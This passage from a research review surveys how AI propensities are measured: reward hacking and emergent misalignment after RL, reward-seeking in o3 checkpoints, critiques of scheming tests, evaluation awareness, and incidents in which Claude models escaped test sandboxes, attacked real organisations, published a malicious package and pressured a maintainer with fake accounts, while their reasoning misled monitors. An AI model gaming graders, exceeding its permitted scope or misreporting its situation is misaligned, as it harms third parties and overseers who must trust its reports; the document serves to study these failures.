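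They also report more misalignment without the penalty, but their numbers are mixed. For Olmo 32B with one style of hint, the overall score was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. For Olmo 7B in the prompted setting, it was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02, and the model framed the colleague 18% of the time in both cases. If the effect on reasoning is real, a routine technical setting could still hide bad tendencies from anyone who looks for them by reading a model's reasoning. Raising β much further isn't an easy solution, because Koller proves that limiting drift in the reasoning also limits the model's expected reward.

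### Why the open result was weaker

Hacking was consistent across the institute's models, but broad misalignment varied, and most of the increase in misalignment came from one or two of the four tests. The team had already tried harder problems, more exploration and different ways of describing the shortcuts.

The models may be less prone to emergent misalignment, at least on these tests. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, as in the original experiment, raised its overall score by only about 4 points. That is comparable to the scores after RL, so the RL stage alone can't explain the weak result.

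Another possible reason is that three shortcuts are easy to memorise. A model can learn three tricks without developing a general disposition to cheat, but it might develop one if it faced hundreds of different flaws. The team also suggests that open models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing, or may have too weak a sense of self to conclude "I am a bad model" from doing bad things. Midtraining on documents about AI safety, or training that gives the model a definite character, could change this. The institute hasn't tested any of these explanations, or any models above 120 billion parameters.

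One small experiment bears on whether models become misaligned because they see their own behaviour as bad. If they do, inoculation prompts, which tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, should reduce misalignment. The team trained Olmo 7B under six instructions, and the highest rates of misalignment on the monitor and colleague tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence because each instruction had only one run, but the result would make sense if the model had never regarded hacking as bad.

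The institute's pipeline was also unrealistic in ways that may have had opposite effects. The team trained on the documents without mixing in ordinary text, which probably strengthened the documents' influence. It also skipped preference training and any stage that teaches long reasoning, and it is hard to say which way those omissions would push the result.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 suggests that a more capable model and worse environments are not enough to produce broad misalignment. According to the essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a team led by Richard Qi trained a version of Claude on the most flawed RL environments the team could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary Claude on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such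 things when they told it in the prompt that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in the environment.

The prospect of a grade here resembles the hidden cues in models trained on insecure code. The institute has published its trained models, so it would be fairly easy to check whether they too behave worse when there are signs that they will be graded.

### Testing successive versions of o3

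A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever its grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and tests for it by changing those beliefs. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same model on matched sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

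The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long RL run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
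|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Better absorption of documents by later models could widen the gap without any particular tendency to favor graders, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The researchers tested for this with documents about coding style in which, for example, users preferred single quotes and the grader preferred double quotes. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more and more as RL went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

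Nobody at Apollo designed o3's training to produce reward-seeking, so the experiment on its saved versions doesn't have to assume, as a small fine-tuning experiment does, that artificial training resembles real training. The saved versions also come from the same training run and differ mainly in how much RL they have had. But this is only one run, and outside researchers can't repeat it. The run left out safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

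The beliefs, by contrast, are artificial. The documents made false and sometimes absurd claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on one kind of loop in Python. The team used documents because a model would probably disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. But training on documents about honesty and promises also made honesty more prominent. In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises to well below its level before the fine-tuning, even though one set described a grader with no interest in honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone. It measures how strongly the model would respond if it firmly held a given belief, but gives little evidence about which beliefs it will hold when people use it.

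Højmark and colleagues separately tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. This fits the Claude experiment, where training on flawed tasks mainly changed how the model behaved when it expected a grade.

RL doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the method on Olmo 3 before and after RL and found no such increase. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Olmo's RL stage was presumably much smaller than o3's, and its tasks were different.

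Current models from the largest developers seem to do relatively little overt reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 over 25 scenarios, while models from several other developers had rates in double figures. A low rate shows that a developer can reduce overt hacking. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that aims for whatever its grader rewards would also stop hacking once it believed that graders punish hacking.

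### Why varied training favours general strategies

A model could learn a separate trick for each training task, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that everywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

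A simplified calculation, which is not the framework itself, shows why this could happen. Suppose RL consists of N batches divided equally among K environments. A general strategy gains g in log-weight in every batch. A trick that works in only one environment gains a larger amount, s, but only in that environment's N/K batches. At the end,

log(general / trick) = log(general / trick at the start) + N · g − (N / K) · s.

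Let N be 1,000, g be 0.01 and s be 0.02, and let the trick start out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy.

| Environments | Gain of the general strategy | Gain of each trick | General strategy : trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 : 22 million |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 : 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 : 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 8 : 1 |

The trick is twice as effective where it works, but with enough environments it comes up too rarely in training to stay ahead. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could start with a lower probability and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough. Redwood Research makes a similar argument in words, that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected.

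The calculation assumes that the general strategy has the same benefit in every environment. But in an environment without flaws, a reward-seeking model and an honest one might do the same work and earn the same reward, so RL would favor neither. Reward-seeking probably depends on the variety of environments in which pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing the task. The calculation also assumes that a rare strategy grows as fast as a common one, contrary to the Beam formula, so it may overstate how easily the general strategy recovers.

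If the prediction is right, small RL studies may underestimate some dangers. The institute's models trained on one kind of problem with three shortcuts, and these conditions favour memorised tricks. Little general misalignment in those models would be weak evidence about a developer that trains on thousands of environments, some with flaws nobody has noticed. Narrow fine-tuning raises the opposite worry, because undiluted data is likely to exaggerate an effect. A small team could test the prediction by keeping the number of batches fixed, varying the number of flawed environments, and checking how the models behave in a flawed environment they haven't seen.

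### Good tendencies can spread too

The same argument applies to honesty or caution, as long as RL rewards them in enough different situations. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues). The team described 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create realistic conversations to test them in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one, a user planning a blog post about turmeric asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer must plainly retract the claim.

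The researchers then replaced 5% of an ordinary RL data mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built or that OpenAI already used, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and dishonest tool use, although the conversations had not trained the model to use tools honestly.

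To check that the gains did not come from overlap between the training and the tests, the team trained another model using only health conversations for the 5%. It improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including reward hacking in code. The transfer was broader than in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, where documents about well-behaved AIs had no consistent effect on chat or agentic tests. One possible reason is that this experiment rewarded the model for its own good behavior instead of having it read about other AIs behaving well, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that RL was responsible.

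This experiment resembles real training much more closely than most propensity experiments do, since 95% of the RL data was a developer's ordinary mix. Its results are hard to interpret, though, because a grader scored the good behaviour and most of the tests have graders too. A model that had learned that graders reward careful, honest answers might improve on nearly all the tests, including those outside health, without becoming more honest when nothing suggests its answers are being checked. Højmark and colleagues make this argument about alignment tests in general.

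Some of the OpenAI results are harder to explain that way. When the team later trained the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model with the beneficial training kept more of its good behaviour than the comparison model. It also resisted prompts meant to make it behave badly, while still responding to prompts for better behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that they haven't isolated the source of this resistance. A direct check would be to give both models documents about a grader that dislikes honesty, as in the o3 experiment, and see which stays honest.

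## How realistic the test situation is

Every experiment described so far, including OpenAI's beneficial training, uses a test as a proxy for what the model does in ordinary use. Some kinds of test are better proxies than others.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model hides its own mistakes. The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice question in which the model has accidentally deleted a customer's file and must choose between admitting it and quietly restoring an old copy. In an open-ended chat test, the customer writes that a file is missing, and a grader, usually another model, judges the reply. In a staged agentic task, the model works in a mock office system where one of its commands deletes the file, and the researcher checks whether its final report mentions the loss. The researcher can also find past conversations in which a real file went missing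 and see how the model handles them.

| Kind of test | What it records | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The option the model picks | Very low, with automatic scoring | The good answer is in the question, so the model only has to recognise it |
| Chat prompt | What the model writes | Low, but each answer needs a grader | The rate depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks |
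| Staged agentic task | What the model does, step by step | High, because someone has to build the setting | The model may notice the staging, or the scenario may leave it little choice |
| Case from real use | How the model responds to something a user really asked | Needs private conversations, and a great many of them | Past conversations may not contain rare or new problems |

Tests of capability are less exposed to this problem, because recognising a maths exam doesn't help a model solve the equations, whereas recognising a test of honesty makes the right answer obvious. A good score on multiple-choice questions may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in its work. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, for example, documents about well-behaved AIs improved the answers to two-option questions but had no consistent effect on agentic tasks. Researchers still use such questions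 because a model can answer one with a single letter, while some of the agentic runs described below took more than 30 hours.

### The case against staged tests

Most claims that current models scheme (covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals) come from staged tasks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase she had invented. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange.

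Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) object that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal, though they do not argue that scheming is impossible. According to one well-known story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

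Many studies also lack a comparison that could rule out a simpler explanation. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers, so the models that did so may have just been following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacks, though they may have been bad moves.

The third criticism is that nobody has clearly defined what counts as scheming. A typical scenario gives a model two conflicting goals and a sinister way to resolve the conflict. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model told to recommend one dessert learns that another is better. Nobody would think the model dangerous if it wavered between the two. In a scenario where models blackmailed an employee, the designers had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. The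 result shows that models can blackmail someone but gives little indication of how often they would.

Lastly, the paper objects to claims that a model "pretends" or "understands" that it is scheming, because a model can play many roles. Scheming in one role doesn't show that the model would scheme in others, just as playing a gangster on stage doesn't make an actor dangerous at home.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate eight objections. One is that researchers are really worried about future models, but they reply that the published papers make claims about current ones. They concede that AI improves so quickly that a study could be obsolete before every control condition is in place, but they think the field puts too much weight on speed. They also reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because weak claims damage the whole field's credibility. Another objection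 is that models which scheme only on instruction may later do so spontaneously. They answer that nobody knows how capability and propensity grow together, so researchers must test each separately.

Another objection is that anecdotes are enough when the concern is the worst case. The reply is that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have cheated or made a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. This is right about propensities, but a single case can still show that a behavior is possible. The paper similarly treats a model's written reasoning as suggestive, but not as a full record of how the model reached its answer.

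The remaining objections are that the ability to scheme is dangerous whatever a model's propensities, and that scheming can be part of following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues answer that merely obedient behaviour is less worrying and shouldn't be called scheming. They add that people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only if models stop when told to, and incidents in 2026 showed that they sometimes don't.

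### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people were overseeing it. The table gives the percentage of transcripts for each measure.

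| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Real conversations with a new last reply | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |

The separate copy recognised almost every conventional test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. But the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests and about one in 80 of the reward-hacking tests. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to equating the ability to recognise tests with awareness of being tested. They compared this to an image classifier, which can tell indoor photographs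 from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. The gap in the table supports their objection, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Staged tests can be harder to recognise than this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones. UK AISI used it to test three Claude models and found no sabotage of research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

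Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p₁ when it takes a situation to be a test and p₀ when it doesn't. If it takes a fraction d of test situations and a fraction d* of real ones to be tests, the test result differs from the real rate by

[d · p₁ + (1 − d) · p₀] − [d* · p₁ + (1 − d*) · p₀] = (d − d*)(p₁ − p₀).

A model that can recognise tests may look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how it reacts to them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Its rate of misbehaviour in real use is then 10%. If it is on its best behaviour when it recognises a test, and misbehaves only 2% of the time, the measured rate will be 2.8%. If it instead treats the tests it recognises as make-believe, and misbehaves in 40% of them,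 the measured rate will be 37%.

The formula assumes that test and real situations are otherwise alike. In the formula, the bias disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, or if it suspects a test no more often during testing than in real use. OpenAI's method aims for the second condition.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues start with a user's conversation with an earlier model. They pick one of the user's messages at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user worked through a budget with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to check a total, GPT-5.4 answers that last request, but the user never sees the answer. A grader model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how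 often the new model will misbehave. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations.

The team used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which were collected because they had caused trouble before, predicted the right direction in seven. Across three releases, the method's forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

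It was harder to improve on the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The new method was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations after release. If r(5.4→5.2) is its rate in GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its rate in its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use, then

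r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from generating replies outside the real product. The second caused most of the large errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch, which they have since corrected, in the software that generated the replies. So even a test that uses real conversations can fail if the software running it is unrealistic in some detail.

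Agents are harder to test this way, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

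Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. With that accuracy, researchers can tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not whether a failure has become twice as common.

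The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The researchers propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That wouldn't help with failures that depend on something new, such as a tool the earlier model never had, because no past conversation involves it. Their audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, but this is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it could miss misbehaviour that develops over hours of work.

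### Exercises that turned out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models mistook real systems for part of a test. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the aim is to retrieve a secret from a mock computer network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all probably run by security firms that scan new software.

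The models in these incidents had been told to hack something and the usual safeguards were off, so the working conditions were not ordinary. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But the incidents are a valuable check on staged tests because their consequences were real. Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

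The incidents also weaken a common defence of models that misbehave in staged tests, which is that they knew the situation wasn't real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation when it was not.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested several models in them. One simulation was an exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another gave models coding tasks that they could finish only by getting past the barrier around their test environment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the exercise or tried to cross the barrier in the coding tasks.

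| Model | Impossible exercise | Coding jobs behind a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

A ranking of models from one scenario may not hold in another. Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 was worse in the coding jobs. In a third scenario, modelled on an attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face, no production model attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward-hack attacked in 38% of runs. The percentages in the exercise are probably higher than they would be in a fixed set-up, because the AI that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

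### What models say and what they do

Anthropic also reran the original transcripts from chosen points, changing what the model saw or stopping to ask it questions. The results show that a model's answers can differ greatly from its behavior. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of it as real.

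Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added stronger evidence that the repository was real. The share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the repository might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated one instead.

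Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them. But it raised the question of permission in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

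This suggests that stated and actual behaviour differ partly because a question makes the model consider something it might never consider while working. A questionnaire then measures how well the model judges an issue once someone has pointed it out, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when working alone. The effect of raising an issue can also wear off. A reminder to stay within the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

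The wording of a question also affects the answer. Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was possible in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. Its reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated, could also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given this reasoning and about 50% without it.

### Replaying the July incident

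UK AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. This time the internet connection was deliberate, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the models had no instruction to avoid it. In its first account, UK AISI could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

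The institute recreated the situation in a simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This edit did not make Mythos 5 attack less often.

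One possible explanation is that the model didn't believe the edited summary, which was false. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. Honest confusion should also have led to mistakes in both directions, whereas The Indian Express reports that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking that targets were simulated, and never for thinking that they were real.

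Anthropic's explicit statement about a live host did stop Mythos 5 from using its original route, which seems to conflict with this result. The tasks were different, and the position of the message may also matter. Anthropic put its statement directly before the next action, while the institute put its warning in a summary of earlier work.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because, in one case, a model said the same about real people. However, the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation still isn't an estimate of the rate in real use.

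Good behaviour is harder to interpret. When Anthropic replayed the July transcript from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

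In the formula above, better training would lower p₀, the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test, whereas greater awareness would raise d and leave p₀ unchanged. Anthropic's impossible exercise gives some support to the better training explanation, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake, and did less harm even when they did conclude this. But this comparison relies on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which was unreliable in Mythos 5. A cleaner test would compare old and new models in a simulation that neither can distinguish from real use.

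Newer models don't always behave better. In September 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

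## Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks show how hard it is to compare the tendencies of models that differ in ability. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in UK AISI's simulations, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. To complete an attack, a model must both attempt it and have the skill to finish it. Astra is the more capable model, so its higher rate could come from more attempts, better hacking or both.

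When the researchers told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, it completed substantially fewer attacks. The instruction didn't make Astra any less able, so part of the 29.2% must come from what it was inclined to do or what it thought it was allowed to do. Ordering Sol to carry out the simulated attack would help check whether its 6.3% reflects restraint. If it usually failed even under orders, the 6.3% would be little evidence of its inclinations.

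### How harm can rise while inclination falls

Suppose a model tries a harmful act in a fraction t of its opportunities and succeeds in a fraction s of its tries. The rate of actual harm is then

h = t · s.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Tries the act | Succeeds when it tries | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Stronger | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |

The stronger model is 60% less inclined to try, but it causes about seven times as much harm (0.4 × 18 = 7.2). It would therefore look worse than the weaker model on a test that counts only damage, but better on one that counts attempts. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs to know the harm. The attempts matter for studying whether safety training works, and also for using a weak model as an early warning, because the weak model's success rate will soon be out of date.

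Attempts are harder to count than damage, because a clumsy model that deletes a log file may be hiding evidence or just tidying up. The attempt rate t can also depend on the chance of success, since a model that expects to fail may not try. In that case, t would rise with capability even if the model's willingness to act when success is likely stayed the same.

Inability can also look like bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner needed small models with faults that training could correct. They excluded any safety benchmark on which a model scored below 0.05 out of 1, because such a low score might mean the model lacked an ability. For example, a model that never admits uncertainty may be unable to tell what it doesn't know, in which case training it to be more candid would not help.

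### When more of a propensity helps and when it hurts

Even a clean measurement of a propensity doesn't show whether a stronger model will do better or worse, because the right amount depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues represent this with the hill-shaped curve from the start of this report. The full version, with the same symbols, is

P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)),

with r = (u − l)/2, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

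The last two adjustments keep the top of the hill at 1 however narrow the range is. For example, a model might have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly. The range is narrower in the first case, but a model with no colour preference should get both right.

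In the earlier choice between $10 for certain and two gambles, the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1. With a = 1, a model's success rate rises from about 54% at a risk aversion of −3 to 100% at −1, then falls to about 54% at 1 and about 4% at 3. So even if successive models became more cautious at a perfectly steady rate, they would do better on some tasks and worse on others.

The measurements do not suggest a regular drift. When not prompted to take or avoid risks, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely reckless, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78, which is rather cautious. Two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled into Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 1.10 and 0.95. In this small sample, scores differed far more between two releases of the same family than between two models with a ninefold difference in size.

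Knowing the propensity still improved predictions a little. The team trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, and scored it by AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier to score privacy attacks. Adding propensities to the capability ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average on benchmarks the program had not seen, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The gain was negligible on benchmarks used in training.

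### Laws for capabilities

Capabilities are easier to extrapolate because pretraining reduces one quantity, the loss, in a regular way. In the usual formula, a model with p parameters trained on d tokens of text reaches a loss of

L(p, d) = ε + G/pᵐ + H/dⁿ.

Here ε is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, and researchers estimate the other constants from small models. If m were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term, whatever the model's original size.

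Many researchers had concluded that such laws fail for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace the failures mostly to poor tuning. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four training configurations at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. The smallest models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Propensity experiments on small models may be similarly sensitive, though nobody has shown this.

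The law can also be extrapolated only a limited distance. When Lourie and colleagues fitted it to several independent samples of small models, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each gave a different estimate of ε. They recommend using small experiments to understand how a design behaves as it grows, and warn against simply picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

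Loss is useful because it tracks ability. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. Scores on individual tasks are less regular. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, with small models doing no better than chance and larger ones improving steadily.

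Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict such a jump from models that had not yet made it. They described a model's score on a task as

score = F · max(E − L, 0) + S₀,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, S₀ is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. Fine-tuning on the task made the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still. The team measured this shift for different amounts of data D and fitted the curve

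E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to find the loss at which a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. They tested this on four benchmarks, including school mathematics, that larger models could already do. The predictions were accurate to within 0.1 units of loss. In some cases, they made the prediction using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the jump.

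The same method would not work for an inclination. It relies on pretraining pushing every later model towards the ability, so that fine-tuning only makes the ability appear earlier. Measuring how little data it takes to fine-tune a weak model to flatter its users doesn't reveal whether the next model will flatter people without being trained to, because that depends on what its developer does after pretraining.

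### Why propensities have no such law

No quantity measured in training predicts honesty or restraint the way loss predicts ability. Pretraining lowers every model's loss, but developers change their post-training from one release to the next, often to correct the previous model's faults. Lourie and colleagues face a related problem with abilities. They restrict their method to changes in the model because equal loss no longer implies equal ability once the data changes, and they know of no good substitute for loss. Propensities probably depend on the data even more than abilities do.

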